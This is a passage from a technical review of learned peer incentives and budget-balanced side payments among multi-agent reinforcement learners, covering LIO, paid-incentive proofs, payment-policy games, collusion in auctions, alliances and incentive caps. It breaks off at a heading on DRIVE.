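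One reviewer pointed out that the paper has no systematic comparison of coefficients. The reviewer suspected that the charge made agents settle into distinct roles, with some working and others collecting the reward, and that a lower charge would make the roles less distinct and reduce the group's return. The Cleanup results are some evidence against this, since clear roles emerged there with almost no charge.

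### A convergence proof without a cost

For the prisoner's dilemma, Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation. Agent 2 moves towards cooperation once the incentive agent 1 offers for cooperating, η_C, exceeds the one it offers for defecting, η_D, by more than 1. They show that agent 1 will learn to offer a difference this large.

Raising η_C by one unit increases agent 2's probability of cooperating, after one update, by k = β/(1 − γ). Agent 2's cooperation is worth 2 to agent 1 whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 expects to gain 2k per round. Raising η_D by one unit reduces agent 1's expected reward by the same amount. Because neither figure depends on how the agents currently behave, the incentive for cooperating rises and the incentive for defecting falls at constant rates. Once the difference η_C − η_D passes 1, agent 2 cooperates more and more. The same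 holds with the agents swapped.

Yang and colleagues prove that free incentives lead to cooperation in this game. The giver's objective in their proof includes no penalty for giving incentives, so the incentive for cooperating would keep rising even after both agents always cooperate. The proof also lets the incentive for defecting become negative, which makes it a fine, but the networks in the experiments cannot produce negative incentives.

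It is easy to add the missing cost and see what changes. Agent 1 pays η_C only when agent 2 cooperates, so if agent 2 does so with probability θ, one more unit of η_C costs θ per round. With the cost coefficient w, the incentive for cooperating then changes in proportion to

$$2k - w\theta.$$

When agent 2 always cooperates, this is positive only if w is less than 2k. Above that level, the incentive shrinks once cooperation is established, the difference drops below 1, and agent 2 starts to defect again. With the learning rate of 0.001 and discount factor of 0.99 from the experiments, k is 0.1, so w would have to be below 0.2. The threshold would be different for neural networks that play five-round episodes, as in the experiments, but the same reasoning applies. LIO weighs the full penalty for the current incentive against the benefit of a single learning step. That benefit is small when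 the step is small, even if the change in the recipient's behaviour lasts for thousands of episodes.

### Paying the full price in the same game

Sun, Pieroth and colleagues (2022), in *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Paid Incentives*, kept LIO's way of learning but made every incentive a budget-balanced transfer by setting each agent's reward to its payoff plus the incentives it receives minus the ones it gives. They object that agents with "unpaid" incentives create value instead of transferring it, so an incentive can exceed the benefit it produces.

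Charging the policy makes no difference in this game. The amount agent 2 owes depends on agent 1's move, so it is the same whether agent 2 cooperates or defects, and it drops out of agent 2's policy update. The charge affects learning only through the incentive function.

For two agents that start out identical, Sun and colleagues prove that lasting cooperation is guaranteed if

$$k\,(R - S) \ge 1,$$

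where R is the payoff from mutual cooperation and S the payoff from cooperating with a defector. Otherwise the probability of cooperation does not converge to 1. In the game that Yang and colleagues used, R − S is 2, so this is the threshold 2k with w set to 1. At a discount factor of 0.99 it requires a learning rate of at least 0.005. Their simulations agree. At a learning rate of 0.004, cooperation and incentives rise and fall in turn. At 0.005, both agents cooperate and the incentive stays at 2.5, and at 0.006 it climbs to the maximum of 3. In another example, with slightly different payoffs, a lower discount factor and unequal starting incentives, the probability of cooperation settled at a fixed value below 1.

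An incentive of 2.5 or 3 is a strange result under a full charge, because the partner's cooperation is worth only 2. Neither agent loses overall, since identical payments cancel, but each would do better to offer less. The explanation seems to be a missing term in the update for incentives. A higher incentive makes the partner cooperate more often, and the giver then has to pay more often. The value function that Sun and colleagues write down includes this effect, but their formula for its gradient does not. (LIO's own cost term avoids the problem because it covers payments in the old episode, which the new policy cannot change.)

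With the term restored and no incentive for defecting, the incentive for cooperating changes in proportion to 2k − kη_C − θ. At full cooperation it settles at 2 − 1/k, which is always less than 2, the value of cooperation. The incentive must be at least 1 to keep the partner cooperating, so k must be at least 1, which corresponds to a learning rate of 0.01. The theorem's threshold is therefore probably too low by a factor of two for these payoffs, but its main point still holds, that cooperation depends on how fast the recipient learns when the giver is charged in full but not when incentives are free.

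### Results in the prisoner's dilemma and Escape Room

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of agents using the neural versions of LIO ended near the best joint reward of −2 per round, as the proof predicts, so the cooperation gain was close to its maximum of 2. The experiment had 20 runs, with 60,000 episodes of five rounds each.

The three positions in Escape Room are a start, a lever and a door. An agent that moves gets a reward of −1 unless enough agents are at the lever. When enough are there, any agent at the door gets 10 and the episode ends. Otherwise it lasts five steps. An agent gains nothing by pulling the lever, so each agent does better if others pull it. The best possible collective return is 10 − 1 = 9 with two agents and one needed at the lever, and 10 − 2 = 8 with three agents and two needed.

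LIO agents came close to 9 and 8 in these two games, again over 20 runs each. In a game with five agents, three of them at the lever, they reached the optimum of 17. The decentralised version also solved the two smaller games but learned more slowly. Ordinary policy-gradient agents either stayed at the start or went to the door, and their collective return was negative. The cooperation gain was therefore around 9 with two agents and 8 with three, or slightly more.

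The incentives went mostly where they were useful. Agents that ended up at the lever received rewards for pulling it and almost nothing for other actions. The agent that ended up at the door received almost nothing by the end of training. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the cost term, since rewarding the agent at the door brings the others no benefit.

But penalizing the giver for its incentives also gives it a reason to offer too little. In a version of Escape Room where only one agent can pull the lever, Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner. The learner kept pulling the lever even though its average reward, including incentives, was below the zero it would have received by staying put. They explain that the learner explores less as training goes on, so once it has a strong habit of cooperating, it may not discover that the incentives no longer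 offset the reward it loses by pulling the lever. Chelărescu writes more generally that a giver penalized for its incentives will reduce them for as long as the recipient's behaviour stays the same.

### Results in Cleanup

Cleanup is a harder test because agents see only images and have to find out what cleaning does. Two agents played on a 7×7 and a 10×10 map, with five runs per method. Yang and colleagues fixed the agents' orientation so that an agent could clean only by going to the river, away from the apples, which left the harvest to the other agent.

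On both maps, LIO agents collected far more reward from the environment than actor-critic or inequity-averse agents without incentives. Actor-critic agents learn an estimate of future reward alongside their policy, and inequity-averse agents lose some reward when they do better than others. The LIO agents earned nearly as much as a single controller that chose both agents' actions to maximise their joint reward. One LIO agent cleaned while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The actor-critic agents learned to clean too, but then competed for the apples.

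To test what the harvesting agent had learned to reward, Yang and colleagues stopped training at intervals and paired it with three scripted partners. One cleaned successfully, another fired the cleaning beam but missed the waste, and a third moved around the river without cleaning. At 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, the harvester gave significantly more for successful cleaning than for missing. After 40,000 episodes, it rewarded misses as well. Yang and colleagues think it may have forgotten the difference because its real partner no longer missed. That is plausible, and a charge of 0.0001 would have done little to correct this mistake, which is the kind of pointless giving they warn about when the giver is charged nothing.

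Two later studies raise doubts about LIO's Cleanup results. *D3C* reports that ordinary agents trained with A2C, another actor-critic method, also reached high welfare in the version of Cleanup that Yang and colleagues used. If that is right, the original baselines may have failed because of how they learned rather than their lack of incentives, and LIO would improve cooperation much less than the plots suggest. *D3C* also describes this version as restricted because apples grow back quickly and agents always face the same way, though Yang and colleagues argue that the fixed orientation makes the dilemma harder.

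Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure (2025), in *Empirical Robustness Analysis of Learning to Incentivize Other Self-interested Agents*, tested LIO in Cleanup under other conditions and found that its performance was sensitive to random starting positions and to whether the incentive function had helpful information built in. In the original experiments, the incentive function received a direct signal of which agents had used the cleaning beam, in addition to the image. Guresti and colleagues also froze the incentive functions after training and let the agents explore again. The frozen incentives did not reliably keep the system stable. LIO's incentives therefore seem to work by continually correcting agents as they learn, and may not support cooperation once they are fixed.

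### Baselines that paid the full price

Yang and colleagues compared LIO with agents that give rewards as an ordinary action and have the full amount deducted from their own reward. In Escape Room, one baseline could add a gift of fixed size to each move, and the researchers tested sizes of 1.1, 1.5 and 2. A second could choose any amount up to LIO's maximum. Both sometimes solved the game, but results varied widely between runs. LOLA, an algorithm that accounts for how its actions will change an opponent's learning, had the same give-reward actions and was also erratic. In the version of Escape Room where only one agent could pull the lever, LOLA found the cooperative solution in 2 of 20 runs. In Cleanup, similar give-reward agents did worse than LIO.

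This comparison changes more than the charge, so it is not clear evidence that a full charge prevents cooperation. The baselines' policies train on reward with the full charge deducted, while LIO's policy trains on reward with no deduction. The policy-gradient baselines also have to discover the value of giving by trial and error within an episode, while LIO calculates it through the recipient's update, using the recipient's policy parameters. Either difference could explain the result. Separating them would require give-reward agents with no charge and LIO agents with the full charge, and the paper includes neither.

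Removing the penalty for giving would probably not have helped the policy-gradient baselines. A free gift has no immediate effect on the giver's reward, so an agent that learns from one episode at a time would have no reason to give more or less. Yang and colleagues tested one agent with a longer horizon, which kept its giving behaviour fixed for many episodes while the recipient learned, then updated on the average environment reward it earned in test episodes afterwards. It learned to cooperate, though much more slowly than LIO. But its training signal left out the penalty for giving, so this agent too differed from the other baselines in both penalty and horizon.

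A later algorithm, MetaGrad, comes closer to the missing comparison. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) replaces peer incentives with a central designer that rewards all the agents. The designer tries to maximise the group's total environment reward minus the sum of all incentives, so its objective includes their full cost. Like LIO, MetaGrad differentiates through the agents' updates and keeps the cost as a separate term in training. It needs the separate term because the designer learns from its reward in the episode after it gives the incentives, but this way of learning doesn't require a low weight on that term.

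In Escape Room with five agents and two at the lever, the designer's best possible score is just under 26, because three agents collect 10 each, while the other two lose 1 each and each need an incentive slightly above 1. MetaGrad converged to about 26, and to about 40 in a game with ten agents and five at the lever. In a two-agent game, the incentive for the lever-puller stayed just above 1 for most of training and the incentive for the agent at the door fell to zero, which is almost exactly the minimum needed to get cooperation.

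A designer that was charged the same amount but learned by standard reinforcement learning solved the game in only one of eight runs, and that run used the random seed on which Yang and colleagues had tuned the method. Because the charge was the same, the learning method made the difference between failure and near-perfect results. This shows that a full charge need not drive incentives to zero before they take effect, at least for a central designer. A peer has less reason to give incentives because it weighs the same payment against only its own gain, whereas the designer counts everyone's.

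## What budget balance prevents and what it lets through

Even when incentives still work under a full charge, the charge affects which ones are worth giving. A self-interested giver that could predict its effect on others would choose to induce different changes in behaviour at different charge rates. The condition below is derived here, not taken from published work, but the derivation takes only a few lines.

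### When a change in behaviour is worth buying

Suppose the recipient could switch to an action that adds G to the giver's environment reward and takes L from its own. It switches if the incentive g for that action is greater than L. The giver loses cg, where c is the charge rate, so it benefits if cg is less than G. Some offer meets both conditions whenever

$$G > cL.$$

At a charge rate of 1, the giver buys the change only if G is greater than L. The pair's joint environment reward changes by G − L, so every such purchase raises it. At a charge rate of 0, the giver buys any change that benefits it, however much the recipient loses. At a rate c between 0 and 1, the giver also buys changes for which G lies between cL and L, and these lower the pair's joint reward by up to (1 − c)L. A charge rate above 1 would block some changes that benefit the pair.

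Two cases show the difference:

| | G = 3, L = 1 | G = 0.5, L = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the pair's environment reward | +2 | −1 |
| Offers that work at a charge rate of 1 | Between 1 and 3 | None |
| Offers that work at a charge rate of 0.1 | Between 1 and 30 | Between 1.5 and 5 |
| Offers that work at a charge rate of 0 | Anything above 1 | Anything above 1.5 |

In the first case, the giver induces the change at every charge rate, and the pair gains. In the second, it induces the change only if the charge rate is below 1/3, and the pair loses. The recipient's total rises in both cases because the incentive exceeds its loss. Under a full charge, the giver must cover that loss from its own gain, whereas a free incentive covers it with reward that isn't deducted from any agent.

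The condition assumes that the giver can predict what its incentive will do. A giver that overestimates G may incentivize harmful changes even when it is charged in full, and one that cannot see the benefit will offer no incentive.

Budget balance also rests on the assumption that a unit of reward is worth the same to both agents. If a designer multiplied all the giver's environment rewards by ten, G would grow tenfold and L would stay the same. A fully charged giver would then induce the same changes as a giver with a charge rate of 0.1 did before the rewards were scaled.

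Finally, the condition covers only two agents' rewards and assumes the giver's behaviour is fixed. If other agents' rewards also matter, or the giver's behaviour changes, a full charge can let harmful incentives through.

### A game of payment policies

Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, studied budget-balanced transfers between agents that act for self-interested users, such as bidding programs that work for advertisers. Each user first chooses a payment policy, which sets how much its agent pays each other agent after every possible combination of actions. Payments cannot be negative and are capped at a large amount. The agents then play the same game many times, each learning from its payoff in the game plus the payments it receives minus the payments it makes. A user's payoff is its agent's long-run average payoff, including payments.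 Choosing payment policies is therefore itself a game between the users.

The results apply to any no-regret learners. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. A no-regret learner's average regret per round falls to zero over time, so it almost stops playing any action that is always worse than another. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such learners end up defecting in almost every round.

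The paper's worked example is a lopsided prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 1/3 if both defect. If only agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 2 and agent 2 gets 0. If only agent 1 cooperates, it gets 0 and agent 2 gets 1. User 1 now has its agent pay 1/3 + ε whenever agent 2 cooperates, where ε is a small positive amount. Agent 2 learns to cooperate, agent 1 keeps defecting, and the payoffs become

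$$\left(2 - \tfrac{1}{3} - \varepsilon,\;\; \tfrac{1}{3} + \varepsilon\right).$$

Here G is 5/3 and L is 1/3, so the purchase is well worth making. It raises the total from 2/3 to 2. Neither user does worse than before, but user 2 gains only ε.

This is an equilibrium of the users' game only if user 1 stops user 2 from buying agent 1's cooperation in the same way. User 1 does this by promising that agent 1 will pay agent 2 the maximum whenever agent 1 cooperates, so agent 1 never cooperates and never has to pay. To change this, user 2 would have to return more than the maximum, which the limit on payments rules out.

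Kolumbus and colleagues also prove a general condition for a profitable payment policy. Let x be how the agents play without payments, and let y be an outcome that user i would like instead. Rearranged, the condition is

$$u_i(y) - u_i(x) > \sum_{j \neq i}\left[\max_{s_j} u_j(s_j, y_{-j}) - u_j(y)\right],$$

where u is the payoff from the game itself. The left side is user i's gain. Each bracket is what agent j could gain by abandoning y while the others stick to it, so it is what user i must pay to keep agent j there. With one recipient, and with the giver's own action unchanged, this is G > L, the condition for a charge rate of 1.

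### Protection for the recipient

Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in two-player games, no user is worse off in an equilibrium with payments than it would be without any. If a user were worse off, it could switch to a policy that returns every payment its agent receives and makes no others. Both agents would then learn from the original payoffs, and the user would get what it gets without payments. Since the user would gain by switching, the original policies could not have been an equilibrium.

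This result limits coercive leverage, and its proof depends on budget balance. With it, agent 2 can cancel a transfer of 5 from agent 1 by returning it, which restores both agents' original rewards. With free incentives, sending 5 back adds 5 to agent 1's reward but takes nothing from agent 2, so the original 5 still influences agent 2's behaviour. Agent 2's user would need another defence, such as a filter that removes incoming rewards before the agent learns from them.

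The theorem does not determine how the users divide the gain, and in the worked example user 1 keeps nearly all of it. The theorem applies only in equilibrium, when each user has chosen its best response to the other's payments, so its guarantee does not cover a user that leaves its own payments at zero whatever the other does.

### Why users would pay when learners stop giving

Kolumbus and colleagues call a game stable if no user can gain by introducing payments when nobody else is making any, and show that many games are not stable. If the outcome with the highest total payoff is already an equilibrium but the agents have settled on something worse, some user can profit by steering them to it, at a cost per round that shrinks to zero. In two-player games where learning leads to a single pure outcome, a user who would have done better by committing to a move first can also gain, by promising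 to pay the other player a large amount if it makes any other move.

Some prisoner's dilemmas are stable. In a symmetric version that pays 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone, Kolumbus and colleagues find that payments are profitable only if defecting alone pays more than 2. The G > L condition gives the same threshold, because the partner loses 1 by cooperating and the payer's payoff rises from 1 to whatever it gets by defecting alone.

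These results seem hard to reconcile with the experiments in which gifts faded as training went on. One reason for the difference is that payment policies tie payments to what agents do. In the medium-risk stag hunt of Wang and colleagues, an agent gets 2 for a joint hunt, 1 for foraging and −6 for hunting alone. The gifts in that experiment did not depend on what the partner chose. A user could instead promise the partner 7.5 only if the partner hunts alone. Hunting alone would then bring the partner 1.5, so hunting would beat foraging whatever the user's own agent did. Once the partner learned to hunt and the user's agent learned to join it, the user would no longer owe the payment, so even this large promise would require the user to pay almost nothing in the long run.

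The other reason is that an agent with a gift action loses reward long before it sees any benefit. A payment policy stays in force until the agents have adapted to it, and the user judges it by the long-run average. An agent under that policy cannot learn to stop paying, because paying is not one of its actions.

Results for learning givers offer some support for this explanation. Yang and colleagues' longer-horizon agent learned to cooperate, though it was not charged for its incentives. Sun and colleagues' agents, which were charged in full, kept cooperating only if the recipient learned fast enough. In both cases, the giver had to allow the recipient time to respond before judging the incentive.

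Fading gifts are therefore poor evidence that budget-balanced transfers are unprofitable. But the theory does not show that learning agents would find the profitable ones. It assumes that users know every payoff in the game and choose their policies once. Kolumbus and colleagues leave open how users would reach an equilibrium, and which one they would reach if there were several.

### Promises that bind the giver

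Economists had already asked whether players who can pay each other will reach the outcome with the highest total payoff. Ronald Coase's well-known argument suggests they will if bargaining costs nothing and everyone is fully informed. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000; journal version 2005), Jackson and Wilkie tested this argument in a model where players make binding payment offers and then play a game once. They found that the argument often fails.

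Payments lead to the highest joint profit when only one side's behaviour affects the other. If a steel mill's output harms a laundry but the laundry cannot affect the mill, the laundry will pay for exactly the reduction that maximises their joint profit. The G > L condition describes this situation well because the giver has no action of its own to pressure the recipient.

When both players' actions affect each other, a promise can also change what the giver will do. Jackson and Wilkie illustrate this with two people who can each contribute to a public good at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of them, and the second is worth another 3:

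| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Player 1 does not | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. Contributing is then always at least as good as not contributing, so they can reach the best total of 4. But player 1 can do better by instead promising player 2 slightly more than 1 for every contribution, including player 1's own. Player 1 now has a reason not to contribute, because it would have to pay player 2 more if it did. Player 2 still does better by contributing. Player 1 ends up with almost 3 and player 2 with almost nothing, and the total falls to 3.

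Jackson and Wilkie trace the failure to what they call a player's solo payoff, the most it could secure if only it could make offers. In a two-player game, a pair of offers can be stable only if each player gets at least its solo payoff, since otherwise a player could cancel the other's offers and make its own. In the public-goods game, each player's solo payoff is 3, so the two would need 6 in total. The best outcome gives them only 4 in total, so they cannot settle on mutual contribution.

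The same test can favour cooperation. Jackson and Wilkie give a second dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. A player that defects while paying the other 1 to cooperate gets 4 − 1 = 3, the same as from mutual cooperation, so both players can get their solo payoff by cooperating. Each can support this outcome by promising to pay the other 1 if it alone defects, and neither pays when both cooperate.

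This arrangement also seems to work for no-regret learners if each promise is slightly above 1. Cooperation is then the better move whatever the other agent does, and a user that changed its policy could gain only a tiny amount. Kolumbus and colleagues list only the two lopsided equilibria for symmetric dilemmas of this kind and seem to have overlooked the cooperative one. The prisoner's dilemma used by Yang and colleagues also passes the test, but only just, because buying cooperation while defecting gives 0 − 1 = −1, the same as mutual cooperation. A full charge therefore still allows the maximum cooperation gain of 2 in that game, though the users might not choose these promises.

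Promises can also create coercive leverage in a channel that carries only rewards. In Jackson and Wilkie's example, two competing firms each choose how much to produce, production is free, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 10 minus total output. Without payments, each firm produces 10/3 and earns about 11.1. Now suppose only firm 1 can make offers. It promises to pay firm 2 100 if firm 1 itself produces any amount other than 6, which commits firm 1 to producing 6. Firm 2 could then earn at most 4 by competing, so firm 1 can pay it just over 4 to produce nothing. Firm 1 ends up with almost 20 and firm 2 with about 4.

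The transfer is budget-balanced, and the firms' joint profit rises from about 22.2 to 24, but firm 2 loses nearly two thirds of its profit. Firm 1 never had to compensate firm 2 for that loss, because the promise of 100 had already reduced what firm 2 could earn by refusing. The loss L in the purchase condition depends on the recipient's alternative, which the giver made worse in this case.

Firm 2 could defend itself by promising to return the 100, which would cancel firm 1's commitment. Kolumbus and colleagues' theorem for two players relies on this defence. An ordinary learner that responds only to its own rewards has no such defence and would learn to take the 4.

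The order in which players make offers may also matter. Jackson and Wilkie argue that their general conclusion holds if players take turns, as long as each can respond to the other. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that offers made in turn allow more efficiency of a certain type than simultaneous offers do.

### Losses outside the bargain

A giver under a full charge has to compensate the recipient for its loss L, but nobody has to compensate third parties. If a change in behaviour raises the giver's environment reward by G and reduces third parties' by H, the total changes by G − L − H. The giver still rewards the change whenever G is greater than L, so the incentive lowers the total if H is greater than G − L.

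Kolumbus and colleagues work this out for auctions, where the third party is the seller. They assume that the same kind of item is sold in every round and that each bidder's value for it stays the same. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose one bidder values the item at 1 and the other at 0.8. If both bid their values, the first wins and pays the seller 0.8.

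The first bidder's user can have its agent pay the other a small amount, say 0.01, for bidding zero. The user also promises a very large payment if its own agent bids anything other than 1. Its agent then learns always to bid 1. The second bidder cannot profitably outbid that, so it learns to bid zero and take the 0.01. The seller receives some revenue while the agents are still learning and nothing after that.

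Kolumbus and colleagues prove that such an arrangement is an equilibrium, to within a small margin, with any number of bidders as long as a single bidder has the highest value. The bribe is tiny because the second bidder would have lost anyway. L is close to zero and G is 0.8, all of it from the seller. The item still goes to the bidder who values it most, so the payments redistribute money without reducing the total.

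Collusion also wastes some of the item's value in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. The results here cover mean-based learners, which mostly choose actions that have done well so far. Without payments, such learners settle on a price equal to the second-highest value. With two bidders, the stronger bidder can gain by paying the weaker one for each bid of zero. The best payment is half the weaker bidder's value.

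For values of 1 and 0.5, the formulas in the paper give the following averages per auction:

| | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger bidder | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Weaker bidder | 0 | 0.25 |
| Seller | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The bidders together gain about 0.31, while the seller loses about 0.40. The remaining 0.09 is lost because the weaker bidder now wins about 18% of the auctions, although the item is worth less to it. This is close to the largest loss that Kolumbus and colleagues find for any pair of values, about 9% of the total. In their 100,000 simulated auctions with a standard no-regret algorithm, the bids and winning rates closely matched the theory.

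In the table, only the stronger bidder pays. Kolumbus and colleagues also prove that when both can pay, every equilibrium of the two-bidder game leaves both bidders better off and the seller with less revenue.

Learning agents can sometimes collude without payments, but it is harder without the direct reason to compete less aggressively that payments give each agent. Earlier theoretical work showed that collusive bidding in first-price auctions is consistent with no-regret learning, but Kolumbus and colleagues know of no natural process that had previously led learners to it. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) similarly reports that no-regret learners in simulations of price competition reliably settled on competitive prices, even though the no-regret property alone does not rule out higher ones.

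The transfers need not ever be paid. Jackson and Wilkie consider two firms selling the same product, where the cheaper firm takes the whole market. Each can promise to pay the other half the monopoly profit if it undercuts the monopoly price. A firm that undercut slightly would earn almost the whole monopoly profit but owe half of it to its rival, so neither gains by undercutting. Both charge the monopoly price, and consumers pay more. The two firms that choose quantities cannot sustain full monopoly output in this way, because each could secure at least 20 on its own and the monopoly profit is only 25. Jackson and Wilkie point out that this benefits consumers.

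Kolumbus and colleagues see an existing example in blockchain markets, where trading bots pay to have their transactions carried out before others. This allows forms of price manipulation that would in some cases be illegal in traditional markets.

### Alliances among three or more agents

In the auction examples, the seller is outside the payment channel and cannot respond. But with three or more agents, even one that can make payments may be unable to protect itself. The proof that nobody ends up worse off in a two-player game relies on each agent being able to cancel a payment by returning it. The proof fails with three or more agents because an agent cannot return a payment that two others make to each other.

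With three or more players, commitments also become harder to undo. Jackson and Wilkie describe a player that promises a large sum M to each of two others if it makes a certain move. To cancel the promise, one of them would have to hand back 2M while receiving only M. Players can use such promises to hold each other to good or bad outcomes. Every equilibrium of the original game is still possible when players can pay each other, and so is any outcome in which everyone does at least as well as in one of those equilibria. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, side payments can therefore support mutual cooperation without ruling out mutual defection.

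*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* shows how two agents can use agreements against a third. The paper uses the chip-giving game in which learners stopped giving to each other. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins, and tied winners share a reward of 1. If all three players discard their chips, each gets 1/3. If two exchange chips instead, they get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing.

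The researchers added contracts. At every step, each agent could propose one by naming a partner, an action for the partner and an action of its own. If two agents proposed the same contract, the environment forced them to carry it out. These contracts exchange actions, not reward, but they have the same effect on a third party as a budget-balanced transfer. When two of the three learners could make contracts, they learned to exchange chips and consistently shared the win. The agent that could not make contracts went from 1/3 to 0.

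When all three agents could make contracts, they competed for partners and their rewards fluctuated throughout training. In another version, an agent that failed to keep a contract within six steps lost 1 unit of reward. The agents still formed pairs that shared the win and left the third with nothing, although they exchanged fewer chips than under binding contracts.

Opportunities for such alliances may be common. The researchers generated 1,000 random symmetric three-player games, each with two actions per player and the same total reward for every outcome. In 54% of them, one player could follow a fixed policy that put the other two in a social dilemma. A channel that helped those two cooperate would raise their joint reward, and the third player would lose the same amount.

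## Limits on the size of an incentive

A charge gives the giver a reason to keep its offers below what it gains from them, while a cap limits the offers directly. If a giver can send at most K per decision, and the channel carries rewards but no penalties, then a recipient that chooses by total reward (environment reward plus incentives) will never give up more than K of environment reward in that decision. This holds at any charge rate, including zero.

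### What a cap can block

The two changes in behaviour considered earlier were a helpful one, with a giver's gain G of 3 and a recipient's loss L of 1, and a harmful one, with G = 0.5 and L = 1.5. If incentives are free but capped at 1.2, the giver can still offer 1.1 for the helpful change, but the harmful one no longer happens because it needs an offer above 1.5. In this example, the cap blocks the same change that a full charge would.

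This works only because the harmful change costs the recipient more than the helpful one. Now add another helpful change, with G = 5 and L = 2:

| | G = 3, L = 1 | G = 0.5, L = 1.5 | G = 5, L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the pair's environment reward | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| Free incentives, cap of 1.2 | Happens | Blocked | Blocked |
| Free incentives, cap of 1.8 | Happens | Happens | Blocked |
| Free incentives, cap of 2.5 | Happens | Happens | Happens |
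| Full charge, no cap | Happens | Blocked | Happens |

No cap can allow the change worth +3 and block the one worth −1, because whether a cap allows a change depends only on how much the recipient loses from it. A charge makes the giver compare that loss with its own gain.

A cap is still useful alongside a partial charge. At a charge rate c, the giver may induce changes that lower the pair's joint reward by up to (1 − c)L. Since L cannot exceed the cap K, the loss is at most (1 − c)K per decision, or 1.08 with a charge rate of 0.1 and a cap of 1.2. The bound adds up over givers, so a recipient with nine partners could receive as much as 9K for one action. The bound also assumes that the recipient has learned to compare its options correctly, unlike the Escape Room learner that kept pulling the lever at a loss.

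In the prisoner's dilemma, let T be the payoff from defecting alone, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection and S from cooperating alone. By cooperating, the recipient of an incentive gives up T − R if the giver cooperates and P − S if the giver defects. Both differences are 1 in the game that Yang and colleagues used, so any cap high enough for agents to reward each other for mutual cooperation also lets a defector reward its partner for cooperating. A defector did this when they paired LIO with an ordinary learner.

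Other payoffs leave a wider range for the cap. If T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −2, an agent gives up 1 by cooperating when the giver cooperates and 3 when the giver defects. Under a cap of 2, a giver can keep its partner cooperating only by cooperating too. But the cap also makes mutual defection harder to leave, because neither agent can offer the other enough to cooperate first.

### Caps in published experiments

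Yang and colleagues chose LIO's caps so that incentives could outweigh any penalty or missed reward from cooperating. When Altmann and colleagues used LIO as a baseline, they based the cap on the largest penalty in each game. The table's first three rows come from the original LIO experiments and the last two from the later ones.

| Game | Cap per giver and step | What cooperating costs the recipient | Other stakes |
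|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | Payoffs run from −3 to 0 |
| Escape Room | 2 | 1 for moving to the lever | 10 at an open door |
| Cleanup | 2 | The apples it misses while cleaning | 1 per apple |
| Coin game | 2 | 1 for leaving another agent's coin | −2 when another agent takes its coin |
| Harvest | 0.25 | 1 for leaving an apple | −0.01 per step |

The caps in the prisoner's dilemma and Cleanup give recipients little protection. A giver in the prisoner's dilemma can offer as much as the whole range of payoffs, and a giver in Cleanup can offer two apples' worth of reward at every step. Only the Escape Room cap clearly limits what a giver can induce, since an incentive of 2 cannot draw an agent away from an open door with a reward of 10.

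In Harvest, by contrast, the cap of 0.25 is so low that an agent would need the maximum reward from more than four neighbours to outweigh a single apple. The cap is also puzzling because the only penalty in the paper's description of the game is 0.01 per step. LIO's weak results in Harvest may be due more to this cap than to a weakness of learned incentives.

### Limits per step, per episode and by share

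A giver can exceed a per-step cap in total by spreading the reward for one action over many steps, because policy-gradient learning credits an action with the reward that follows it. With a cap of 2 and a discount factor of 0.99, rewards over 50 steps are worth up to 79 to the recipient at the time of the action. The giver must be able to tell at later steps whether the recipient took the action, which LIO's incentive function can do only if the current observation shows it.

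An episode budget prevents this because it limits the total however the giver spreads it. Without a limit per step as well, though, the giver can spend the whole budget on one decision. Lupu and Precup's fixed budget limited each of the ten agents to 40 units per episode and 1 unit per use of the beam. Nine agents could still, in principle, send the tenth a total of 360 units in an episode. Yang and colleagues mention budgets as an alternative to LIO's cost term but don't test one.

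A designer can instead limit the incentive to a share of the giver's or the recipient's reward. A share of the giver's reward keeps the giver from promising more than it has, but a giver with a high reward can still strongly influence a recipient with a low one. A share of the recipient's reward would follow the recipient's stakes more closely, but it would have to be based on the reward the recipient could have earned. An agent that spends the whole episode cleaning a river collects no reward, so a limit based on its actual reward would prevent its partners from giving it any incentive.

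### MATE's fixed token

In MATE, the token exchange by Phan and colleagues, agents do not choose the size of an incentive. Every token has the same value x. Altmann and colleagues give the resulting payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | R + 2x, R + 2x | S + x, T − x |
| Agent 1 defects | T − x, S + x | P, P |

Cooperating with a defector is at least as good as defecting if S + x ≥ P. Cooperating with a cooperator is at least as good if R + 2x ≥ T − x. Together these require

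$$x \ge \max\left\{P - S,\; \frac{T - R}{3}\right\}.$$

For the usual payoffs, the token must be worth at least 1, the larger of 1 and 1/3. The original MATE experiments used a value of 1, which leaves an agent indifferent between cooperating with a defector and defecting. Altmann and colleagues note that other papers on peer incentives also use a value of 1 without analysing it.

MATE is not always budget-balanced. When one agent defects, it loses x and its partner gains x. When both cooperate, each gains 2x, which adds 4x to the group's total. With a token value of x = 1, the pair's total reward for mutual cooperation is +2, instead of the −2 it would get from the environment alone.

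Because x is fixed, an agent that follows the protocol cannot raise its offer to get a bigger concession. But with a cooperative partner, a token worth x shifts the payoff gap between cooperating and defecting by 3x, because the agent gains 2x if it cooperates and loses x if it defects.

### DRIVE: transfers that follow the rewards

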